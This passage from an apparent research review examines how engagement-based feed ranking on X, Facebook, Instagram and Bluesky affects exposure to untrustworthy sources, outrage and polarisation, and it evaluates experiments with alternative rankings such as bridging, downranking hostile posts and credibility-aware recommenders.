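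This suggests that Twitter's ranking did not boost posts for expressing conservative opinions. However, the analysis is observational, and the slant remains even if this explains it. If Musk mostly replied to right-leaning accounts, boosting the accounts he replied to would still fill feeds with right-leaning posts.

### What a reply signals

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares what people see on X with what they say matters to them. In September and October 2024, 715 American users completed a standard psychological survey of 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism. A browser extension collected each user's algorithmic and chronological feeds, and the researchers labelled the values each post expressed.

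People generally followed accounts that reflected their values, but the posts that X's ranking amplified tended to clash with those values. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, X was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe. It was most likely to demote posts about caring for people, being dependable and protecting nature. The clash was more than four times as strong for Democrats as for Republicans.

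Epstein and colleagues attribute this to replies. Users mostly liked posts that matched their values but often replied to posts that did not. Replies were only 6.8% of their interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet the ranked feed resembled the posts they had replied to more than the ones they had liked. If this explanation is right, a user who argues with an infuriating post will see more like it. X's 2023 weights, which counted a reply 27 times as much as a like, would encourage this loop.

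The study found that people are more likely to reply to content they disagree with, but the pattern does not apply to likes, which are far more common. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises this too broadly when it says people are more likely to engage with such content.

The study is observational, so other explanations are possible. Epstein told 404 Media that X may contain more right-wing content, which would produce a larger clash for Democrats whatever they replied to. The audit by Morosini and colleagues gives this view some support. Its accounts could like a post, ignore it, follow its author or open the replies, but they never wrote a reply. Yet the left-leaning accounts' ranked feeds had 80% more toxic posts and 22% more right-leaning posts than their chronological feeds, so a user's own angry replies cannot be the whole explanation.

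They may still be part of the explanation. X could have treated opening the replies as a sign of interest. X also predicts each person's reactions partly from those of similar people, so an account that never replies may receive posts that made other left-leaning users reply in anger.

The idea that people reply in anger conflicts with Li and Gao's view that replies are signs of thought. They base that view mainly on the finding that credible sources get slightly more replies. Both groups' data could be right, since a newspaper report about immigration may come from a reliable source but still clash with a reader's values and attract a furious reply. Li and Gao measured source reliability, and Epstein and colleagues measured the clash of values, so neither result shows how much thought went into a reply.

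Researchers could help settle this by sorting a large sample of replies into agreement, questions, corrections and insults, then comparing these categories with fact-checks of the original posts. If false posts mostly attract corrections, a ranking that rewards replies will spread the posts that readers are trying to correct. If accurate posts attract most of the substantive discussion, Li and Gao's threshold rule looks more promising, particularly if X could exclude the insults.

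Testing the feedback loop requires an experiment. X could give randomly chosen users different reply weights, then compare the accuracy and hostility of their feeds and the users' satisfaction. Outsiders could run pairs of identical test accounts and have only one account in each pair reply to posts it is meant to dislike. Morosini and colleagues kept their test accounts from writing anything because the posts could affect real people, so an experiment with replies would need a stricter ethical review.

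Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study by saying that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to gain attention. In July 2026, X therefore multiplied the predicted chance of a reply by 15 for friends' posts, so a 1% chance that a user will reply to a friend now counts as much as a 15% chance of replying to a stranger. Bier said the change cut ragebait roughly tenfold, but X has not published the results.

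Bier gave no data and did not define ragebait, but the statement supports Epstein and colleagues' explanation. It also suggests that the value of a reply depends on whether the people know each other. Replies between friends may often be conversation, as Li and Gao assume, while replies to strangers are more often arguments.

### Switching the ranking on and off

Most of these audits describe what a feed contains. Gauthier and colleagues also tested whether the ranking changes people's opinions. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed, which is the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers analysed these two groups separately to measure the effects of switching the ranking on and of switching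 it off.

| Outcome (change in standard deviations) | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Party loyalty and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The top two figures in the last column are not statistically significant. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the ranked one called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched also gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and took a less favourable view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The shift seems to have been mainly among Republicans and independents.

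Switching the ranking off did not move opinions back. A lack of data is unlikely to be the reason, because the group that switched it off was three times as large as the group that switched it on. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the reason is whom people follow. Users who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative accounts, especially activists, and those accounts' posts would keep appearing even in a chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched (about 24% of posts instead of 15%).

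The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. People who had been using the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they may respond differently to new content. They were also older and better educated on average. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

If the explanation is right, a chronological feed is an imperfect baseline in the other audits too, because it includes accounts that users discovered through the ranking. Comparing the two feeds would therefore understate the ranking's total influence, most of all for people who have used X for years. Even the new accounts in Morosini and colleagues' audit followed users picked from X's own list of suggestions.

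Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on dislike of the other party, while participants in Milli and colleagues' study felt worse about their opponents after reading ranked tweets. The difference may be due to timing, since Milli and colleagues' participants rated their feelings immediately after each tweet, while Gauthier and colleagues asked about general attitudes after seven weeks. Irritation at a tweet may fade, or seven weeks may be too short to change a lifelong loyalty. However, experiments that reorder X's feed to show more or less partisan hostility have changed how people feel about the other party.

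Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry may also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no change in political attitudes. That experiment only tested switching the ranking off for people who had already been using it.

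## Experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let academic researchers alter the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users and survey those users before and after. These experiments were larger than the audits of X and measured users' beliefs as well as the content they saw. In the best-known experiment, a chronological feed contained more content from unreliable sources than Facebook's ranked feed did.

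### Three months with a chronological feed

That result comes from *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues. They recruited participants through invitations at the top of Facebook and Instagram feeds. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school at Guess's university. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group saw a chronological feed while the others kept the ranked one.

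The figures below come from the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). "Untrustworthy" refers to sources that Meta's fact-checking partners had repeatedly found posting falsehoods.

| Content | Average share of feed | Change with a chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% |
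| Facebook, political | 13.5% | +15.2% |
| Facebook, uncivil | 3.2% | −43% |
| Instagram, untrustworthy sources | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Instagram, political | 5.3% | +4.8% |

The increase in untrustworthy content on Instagram was not statistically significant, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

Participants with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform than those with the ranked feed (37% more than the average US user, compared with 73% more; 1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79). They also liked, commented and reshared less. But after three months the two groups did not differ measurably in how extreme their views on issues were, how much they disliked the other party, or how much they knew about politics.

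### Less untrustworthy content, more incivility

Replacing Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources from about 2.6% to 4.4%. If ranking favoured low-quality content, that share should have fallen. Relative to the chronological feed, Facebook's ranking reduced these sources' share by 41%. People spent about 21% less time on Facebook with the chronological feed, but if the number of posts they saw fell in proportion, they still saw about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources in total (1.688 × 0.79 ≈ 1.33).

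The same calculation gives an amplification of about +75% for uncivil posts, so Facebook's ranking promoted them while demoting unreliable sources. Some audits of X measured only hostility, and inferring the effect on unreliable sources from that measure alone would have given the wrong direction on Facebook.

However, Facebook's ranking combined engagement predictions with penalties that Meta applied to sources with repeated strikes from fact-checkers, and a chronological feed removes both. If engagement ranking alone had raised the untrustworthy share from 4.4% to 5.2%, and the penalties had then halved it to 2.6%, the experiment would have produced the same result even though engagement ranking favoured unreliable sources. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that Facebook's whole system favoured these sources in late 2020, but it provides little evidence about engagement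 ranking by itself.

The measure also matches the ranking unusually closely, because the researchers identified untrustworthy sources by the same kind of strikes that Meta used to penalise them. If fact-checkers had missed a misleading site, Meta would not have penalised it and the researchers would not have counted it as untrustworthy.

A companion experiment came closer to isolating the effect of resharing, one way posts spread. The researchers removed all reshared posts from some participants' Facebook feeds, which cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. It also cut political news by more than half, and these participants knew less about current events afterward. Guess explained that reshares contain potentially misleading posts, but even more content from trustworthy sources. The participants' political attitudes did not measurably change either.

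### Emergency changes to the ranked feed

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that the ranked feed in the main experiment contained unusually little misinformation. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, many of them to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but they did not report these changes. Bagchi and colleagues consider that acknowledgement insufficient because the ranking changed during the experiment.

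To estimate the effect, they combined a separate Meta dataset on views of news links with ratings of more than a thousand news sources from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent service. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Ratings from another service, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

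The emergency changes could account for a considerable part of the gap between the two feeds, but probably not all of it. Suppose they cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% for the whole experiment and left the chronological feed untouched. Without them, the ranked feed would have contained about 78% (0.59/0.76) as much untrustworthy content as the chronological one, or 22% less. But 40 of the experiment's 91 days came before 3 November. If the cut applied only to the other 51 days, the ranked feed would have had about 32% less without the changes.

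To explain the whole gap, the changes would have had to reduce untrustworthy content by about 73% from 3 November onwards. That is far above the estimate, but the comparison is rough because Bagchi and colleagues counted links to poorly rated websites, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from repeat offenders. Bagchi and colleagues also point out that a surge of false election claims could have hidden part of the drop. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect.

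If Bagchi and colleagues are right about the cause of the drop, Meta could reduce exposure to unreliable sources within days when it chose to. The objection therefore does not support the idea that ranking inevitably spreads bad content, either. Some employees have said that Meta later withdrew the safeguards to protect growth.

### Removing unreliable sources altogether

Even if a ranked feed contains less untrustworthy content, what remains might still mislead people. Olivier Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues tested this in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (*Science Advances*, July 2026). For the same three months in 2020, they removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of about half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. A source counted as untrustworthy if Meta had given it at least two strikes for posts that fact-checkers rated as misinformation.

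They also measured how common such content was among all adult US users, who had about 231 million accounts on Facebook and 200 million on Instagram. The table gives the figures from AdNews' *STUDY* (2026).

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy share of what the median user saw | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of users who received 80% of all such exposure | 23% | 11% |
| Untrustworthy share for the most exposed 2.5% of users | 14% or more | 10% or more |
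| Untrustworthy posts seen per day, ordinary feed | 5.6 | 22.9 |
| Untrustworthy posts seen per day, sources removed | 2.6 | 10.6 |

Most people rarely saw content from untrustworthy sources, but a few saw a lot of it. Among the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users, these sources supplied roughly 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Most exposure came from sources that users had chosen to follow, and less came from recommendations and reshares. Ranking can still affect how often followers see these sources, but it did not introduce most followers to them during the study.

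News reports put the reduction at about 70%, which applies to the feeds the researchers targeted. The daily figures in the table imply a smaller reduction of about 54%, probably because people also saw these sources elsewhere on the platforms.

The researchers compared ten outcomes for each platform, including belief in false claims, ability to distinguish true claims from false ones, trust in the media and political polarisation. None changed measurably, even among people who had seen the most untrustworthy content beforehand.

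### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed?

A rough calculation shows what "no measurable change" rules out. In a simple comparison of two equal groups of n people, the smallest difference that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √(2/n)

standard deviations. If the volunteers were split evenly between the two platforms, each group had about 4,000 people, which gives 0.06. An effect of that size would move an average person from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. Testing ten outcomes makes detection harder, while adjusting for people's earlier answers makes it easier. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the ranking on shifted opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, and an effect that large would probably have shown up here.

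The test was much weaker for the heaviest consumers. A tenth of the sample would be 400 people in each group, which would raise the smallest detectable difference to about 0.2. The lack of an effect is therefore least certain among the people for whom the removal should matter most.

The change to people's feeds was also small. Facebook participants saw about 250 posts a day, and the change removed three of them. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who wrote the UTS article, contrasts this small change with political attitudes, which form over decades. An effect of 0.02 standard deviations in three months would have gone unnoticed, but it could become important if it accumulated for years. But the chronological feed had changed exposure in the opposite direction, adding nearly two untrustworthy posts per hundred, and attitudes did not change then either.

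Rizoiu's more serious objection is that the experiment counted anything Meta's fact-checking system missed as trustworthy. Meta's partners published only about 300 US fact-checks in January 2020, though matching software applied such verdicts to about 180 million pieces of content during the year. By one estimate, misleading posts about COVID vaccines that were never flagged had 46 times the total impact of those the fact-checkers caught. The experiment left such unflagged posts in people's feeds. It also started from feeds in which the emergency changes had already reduced low-quality content.

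Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, although the lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text. An independent evaluator of the wider project called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta has since ended third-party fact-checking in the United States, so nobody can now repeat the experiment there. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues warn that their results give little guidance on the effects of that decision. The experiment hid sources from some 8,000 people, whereas Meta's decision let every source know that it would no longer face a penalty.

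### Social media use and false beliefs

Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed ordinary users over time without changing their feeds. One panel covered the 2020 election in five survey waves, and the other covered the COVID-19 pandemic in seven monthly waves. Software recorded app and web use for 624 people in the first panel and 1,010 in the second, so the researchers didn't have to rely on people's memory of how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter or YouTube.

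Before each wave, the researchers looked for true and false stories that were getting a lot of engagement on social media. They asked participants how likely a statement from each story was to be true. They scored how well each person distinguished true statements from false ones on a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing would produce 0.5. The average was about 0.75. People did not score significantly worse when they used any of the four platforms more, even if they considered a platform their most important source of news. Heavier self-reported use of YouTube was associated with slightly better scores, as was heavier self-reported use of Twitter in one panel, but the recorded data showed no such pattern.

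This is good evidence against a large general effect of time spent on social media, but weaker evidence about misinformation, because time on a platform is a poor measure of exposure to misinformation. At the median rate of 1.1%, someone who goes from seeing 250 Facebook posts a day to 500 sees about three more from untrustworthy sources and 247 more from other sources, some of which may be accurate news. The study also did not compare ranking methods. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small groups of users could still be affected.

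Another experiment in the 2020 project did find a change in beliefs. Researchers had some users deactivate Facebook for six weeks before the election. According to Li and colleagues' summary, these users knew less about current events but were slightly better at telling true claims from false ones. This suggests that using Facebook can have a small effect on false beliefs, but ranking may not be the cause, because deactivating Facebook removes everything else on it too.

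### Effects on what people post

All these studies compare individual users. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking also gradually changes the supply of information for everyone, as people who post learn which messages spread. If so, ranking could seriously harm the information available to all users even if it has only small effects on individual users' beliefs.

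An experiment on individual feeds would miss such a change. Suppose engagement ranking leads publishers to increase misleading posts from 4% to 6% of their output. People with chronological feeds and people with ranked feeds receive selections from the same posts, so both groups are exposed to the increase. The difference between the groups shows how each feed selects from the available posts, not how ranking affects what publishers post. The *Science Advances* experiment altered fewer than one in 28,000 US Facebook accounts, and no publisher would change its output for so few readers.

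*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) similarly argues that randomised trials suit outcomes in separate individuals better than outcomes that emerge from their interactions. Iyer reports that Guess and colleagues recognised part of this problem, noting that people with the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked, and that those friends may have found what they shared through the ranking.

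These experiments could not detect a change in supply, but that does not show that one occurred. Showing it would require a case in which a platform changed its ranking for everyone and publishers responded.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its ranking would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Internal documents described by Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, show that the company was also worried about falling engagement. It scored interactions with points, and organised the feed to produce as many as possible:

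- **1 point:** a like.
- **5 points:** an emoji reaction, or a reshare without text.
- **30 points:** a significant comment, message or reshare.

Further multipliers depended on how the people involved were connected. Without them, a post with 1,000 likes and 20 significant comments earned 1,600 points, while one with 300 likes and 60 such comments earned 2,100. A publisher could therefore gain by replacing a widely liked post with one that drew fewer likes but more argument.

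That autumn, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that this was happening. A BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts on self-care and animals struggled. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", and mentioned "fad/junky science" among the material that did well.

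Political parties gave similar accounts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard complaints like these from Taiwan and India too, and concluded that publishers and parties were shifting towards outrage and sensationalism.

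These accounts fit Clementson's argument closely and come from people describing their own decisions, but they are self-reports from interested parties. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may prefer to blame Facebook. Provocative publishers also did not always benefit, since the right-wing site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic over the same period. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed.

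Most of the documented change was also in tone rather than accuracy. Facebook's staff did link the ranking to misinformation, however, which they found was unusually common among reshares, and the new formula rewarded reshares. The formula also boosted posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Mark Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it widely if that significantly reduced interactions.

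By autumn 2020, when the election experiments ran, Facebook had already weakened one of the features that its own staff associated with false political content. The ranked feed that Guess and colleagues tested therefore differed from the one that publishers had responded to in 2018, and the emergency changes increased the difference.

### Did the 2018 change affect users?

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement* (2026), model why extra weight on reactions might favour extreme content. Each click on an article adds 1 to its popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η. People share only articles close to their own views, and those with more extreme views share more readily. In the simplest version of their formula, the probability that a person is a sharer is

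1 − e^(−z²/2)

where z is the distance of the person's views from the centre in standard deviations. This gives 12% at half a standard deviation and 86% at two. If η is 0, everyone's click counts equally. If η is 10, a click on a congenial article adds an average of 2.2 for the first person and 9.6 for the second, so extreme users have over four times as much influence on the ranking.

The result reverses if everyone is equally likely to share. Most people's views lie near the centre, so a higher η pushes central articles up the ranking. Germano and colleagues suggest that this describes product reviews and other non-political subjects. The model places the truth at the centre and counts an article as more misleading the farther it is from there. This is a strong assumption, since a moderate claim can be false.

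In Italian surveys from before and after the 2018 change, extreme political positions and hostility between parties' supporters increased more among people who used the internet to form political opinions than among those who did not. US surveys of Facebook users and non-users also pointed towards greater polarisation.

Because the change reached everyone at once, this design can capture effects that result from changes in publishers' behaviour, unlike an experiment on individual feeds. But it cannot separate them from the direct effects of the new ranking. The Italian survey asked about the internet in general, and Italy's general election in March 2018 may have affected internet users differently from non-users. The study again measured political attitudes rather than the accuracy of what people read or believed.

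### Headlines written for Facebook

*Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) provides more direct evidence on supply by comparing the print and online headlines of the same articles in eleven major US newspapers from 2017 to 2024. Because both headlines describe the same story, any difference reflects how editors presented it. The online headlines were more negative and also more partisan, as measured by how often they used phrases typical of one party in Congress.

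On 19 July 2022 Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to show less political content. The partisan slant of online headlines then moved significantly closer to that of the print versions, as expected if editors had been slanting headlines to suit the ranking. The gap in negative emotion between online and print headlines did not change, so either the ranking had not caused it or the new ranking still favored negative headlines.

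Shen also built a statistical model of readers, newspapers and Facebook's ranking. It suggests that readers prefer some slant, but that the ranking roughly tripled the reward for it. In the model, removing this extra reward eliminates about 90% of the additional online slant. These figures depend on assumptions about how editors decide, so the before-and-after comparison is easier to trust.

News outlets may also change what they supply when given better incentives. Garz, in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, studied German newspapers after Facebook changed its ranking in 2013 and 2014 to favour higher-quality content. Political viewpoints within each outlet became less concentrated, by about half a standard deviation.

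Newspapers have professional editors and reputations to protect, so they may respond less than anonymous pages, particularly now that AI has made posts so cheap to produce. Neither study of newspapers measured accuracy. A platform could test how ranking affects accuracy by introducing a ranking change in some countries or languages before others, so that whole groups of publishers face different rules. Fact-checkers could then check random samples of what the publishers post, including posts that nobody shares. Facebook had a partial opportunity to run such a test when it reduced the boost for reshare chains in countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar before deciding whether to do so elsewhere.

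## Ranking feeds differently, and what it costs

The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram mostly removed content from Meta's existing feeds or switched the ranking off. Researchers have since built their own rankings and tested them on real users, often with browser extensions that rearrange a volunteer's feed as it loads. Other proposals try to change what users share, or limit how much they see from any one account. All of these changes can reduce engagement on a platform, and some can make good posts less visible along with bad ones. The largest recent tests measured hostility between parties instead of accuracy, so they provide only indirect evidence about misinformation.

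### Reminding users about accuracy

An accuracy prompt is a short task, such as judging whether a headline is true, that a user completes before deciding what to share. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues argued for such prompts in *Nature* in 2021 because people often share false posts while paying attention to something other than accuracy. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) cites a later meta-analysis in which prompts reduced people's intention to share misinformation by about 10%, for example from 20 of every 100 false posts to 18. The prompts hardly affected the sharing of mainstream news, so they seem to suppress very little good content.

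A small effect on each person can add up along a chain of reshares. Suppose each person who shares a false story leads to 0.85 further shares on average. The average cascade then involves 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7 people. If prompts made everyone 10% less likely to reshare the story, 0.85 would fall to 0.765 and the average cascade to about 4.3 people, a drop of 36%. But if the prompts reached only one user in ten, the drop would be about 5%. The calculation assumes that people act on their stated intentions and do not start ignoring prompts they see every day.

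Prebunking tries to prepare people before they see misinformation, using short videos about common tricks such as false dichotomies. In a large field experiment on YouTube, the most effective video had an effect equivalent to raising a proportion from 50% to about 56%. To predict how this would change sharing, Pisani and colleagues had to assume that the effect lasts a month and that people who are less susceptible to misinformation share proportionally less of it.

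### Limiting how much one account can post

Qiu and colleagues recommended limiting the number of posts, especially from automated accounts. A limit would have a large effect on a chronological feed. Suppose a user follows five accounts that post 20 times a day and 40 that post twice. The five supply 100 of the 180 daily posts, or 56%. A limit of five posts a day per account would reduce their share to 25 of 105, or 24%. However, the limit would apply equally to newspapers and spammers, and news outlets supplied more than a quarter of the posts in chronological feeds on X.

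Limits on resharing are similarly indiscriminate. Removing reshares from Facebook feeds in 2020 cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% but cut political news by more than half, so the ratio of untrustworthy content to political news rose by at least 39%.

A platform can instead let people post as often as they like but give frequent posters less prominence. William Brady and colleagues tested such a ranking on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed was chronological, and another ranked posts by predicted engagement. The third ranked posts by the most prolific accounts lower, and made toxic posts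 less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The third feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. This is good evidence that people don't need outrage to enjoy a platform, at least among Bluesky's left-leaning users.

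The evidence for limiting volume is weaker, because the third feed changed three things at once. Its advantage could have come entirely from how it treated toxic posts. A fourth group, whose feed only ranked prolific accounts lower, would have isolated the effect of limiting volume. The researchers also measured toxicity and outrage, not accuracy.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the position of hostile political posts in feeds. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

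A browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a server, where a language model checked the political posts for eight attitudes. These included hostility to the other party, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between parties and biased evaluation of politicised facts. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. About 11% of the posts participants saw before the change met this standard.

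The researchers ran two experiments in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 participants in all. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the other, it moved additional hostile posts into the feed. After a week, participants rated the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

- **Fewer hostile posts:** 2.11 points warmer than the control group.
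- **More hostile posts:** 2.48 points colder than the control group.

Piccardi and colleagues calculate that American partisans' feelings took about three years to change by this much. But the 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be almost nothing or twice the estimate. The researchers also included only people whose feeds were at least 5% political posts, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened, so the average effect on all X users would probably be smaller. Participants felt less angry and sad while using the altered feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Beckwith writes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that it remains unknown whether the change in feelings towards the other party lasts.

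The 2024 version reports no statistically significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reshares, but the study was too small to rule out losses that would matter to a platform. Participants whose feeds contained fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of the posts they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. If those differences were real, the reshare rate would have fallen by 38% and the like rate by 16%.

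### Five new rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer and larger test. They invited researchers to propose rankings that might improve relations between political opponents, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied the five rankings to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including a control group with ordinary feeds.

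The table shows each ranking's effect on affective polarisation, in standard deviations. This measure combines how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other with how comfortable they would be having friends from the other party. A negative number means less polarisation.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
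| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowers insults, outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones in which a party's supporters defy expectations | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserts news on the user's interests from 95 credible and politically varied outlets | −0.044 |
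| All five combined | | −0.027 |

The estimates for all five rankings showed less polarisation. Together, the rankings narrowed the gap in warmth between the two parties by about 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues describe this as similar to the result of Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, but part of the narrowing came from participants feeling cooler towards their own party. Warmth towards opponents therefore rose by less than 1.5 points, compared with 2.11 in the earlier experiment. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, so a ranking that also covered phones might have a larger effect.

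Average active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. For someone who used all three, the net loss is about 15 seconds a day. The subtitle's claim of less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement" is therefore accurate for X but not for the other two. The increase on X suggests that its own ranking did not maximise the time users spent there.

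#### Credible news without better-informed users

Add News is the most relevant of the five to information quality, because it added posts from sources that outside experts had rated as factual. News made up as much as 15% of the feed. Yet neither Add News nor any of the other rankings improved participants' scores on questions about the news. Participants with Add News also reported worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.068 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news may have upset people, or that the added posts may have displaced ones they valued.

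Those results show that the proportion of credible sources in a feed can rise without a measurable gain in users' knowledge, so a feed's contents alone don't show what users learn from it. Since the test covered only desktop feeds, it may have been too weak to detect a small gain.

#### Approval from both sides

Diverse Approval is a version of bridging, which ranks posts by whether they appeal to groups that usually disagree. A simple way to do this is to multiply the groups' approval rates. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one post, while 45% of each party approve of another. If the parties are equally large, both posts average 45% approval. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the first post and 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20 for the second, so the second ranks higher.

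This protects against posts that succeed by pleasing one side. But if the post with 80% and 10% approval accurately reports a Republican scandal, bridging wrongly demotes it. The experiment also used a language model to estimate what average Republicans and Democrats would value, so it did not test ranking by real votes. Diverse Approval was the only ranking whose users spent significantly less time on X. Their time on Facebook and Reddit stayed about the same.

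Bridging may also distort people's picture of public opinion. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking made people overestimate how often others posted moral and emotional content favouring their own political side. A bridging algorithm reduced the amount of this content in feeds, but made people underestimate how common some of it was.

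### Training a recommender to prefer credible items

A platform can also use ratings of individual items. Deleting false articles from a recommender's training data would discard useful information, since someone who reads dubious health articles is still interested in health. *Generate What You Can Trust* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to learn users' interests from such articles while excluding the false content. It represents each item as a code of four symbols. The early symbols mostly capture the item's topic and style, and the last captures finer details. During training, the system reduces the influence of the last symbol for items labelled as false.

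The table compares the strictest version of this system with a similar recommender that ignores credibility. The hit rate is how often the top five recommendations included the item a user chose next.

| Data | False items in top five, ordinary | False items in top five, credibility-aware | Hit rate, ordinary | Hit rate, credibility-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact (political news) | 11.1% | 0.4% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
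| GossipCop (celebrity news) | 16.8% | 4.0% | 58.0% | 56.1% |
| MHMisinfo (mental health videos) | 8.8% | 4.2% | 19.5% | 22.0% |

The system recommended far fewer false items, and its accuracy fell slightly on one dataset and rose on another. But the researchers tested it only on records of past behaviour, so no user saw its recommendations. It also needs a true-or-false label for every item it learns from, and new posts on a real platform usually have none.

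Cai and colleagues tested a milder version of the system with wrong labels by marking up to 15% of the false items as credible. The share of credible items in its top five recommendations for PolitiFact fell only from 98.6% to 97.8%. They did not test the opposite mistake, treating credible items as false. When false items are rare, that mistake can easily become the more common one, as it can with bot detectors.

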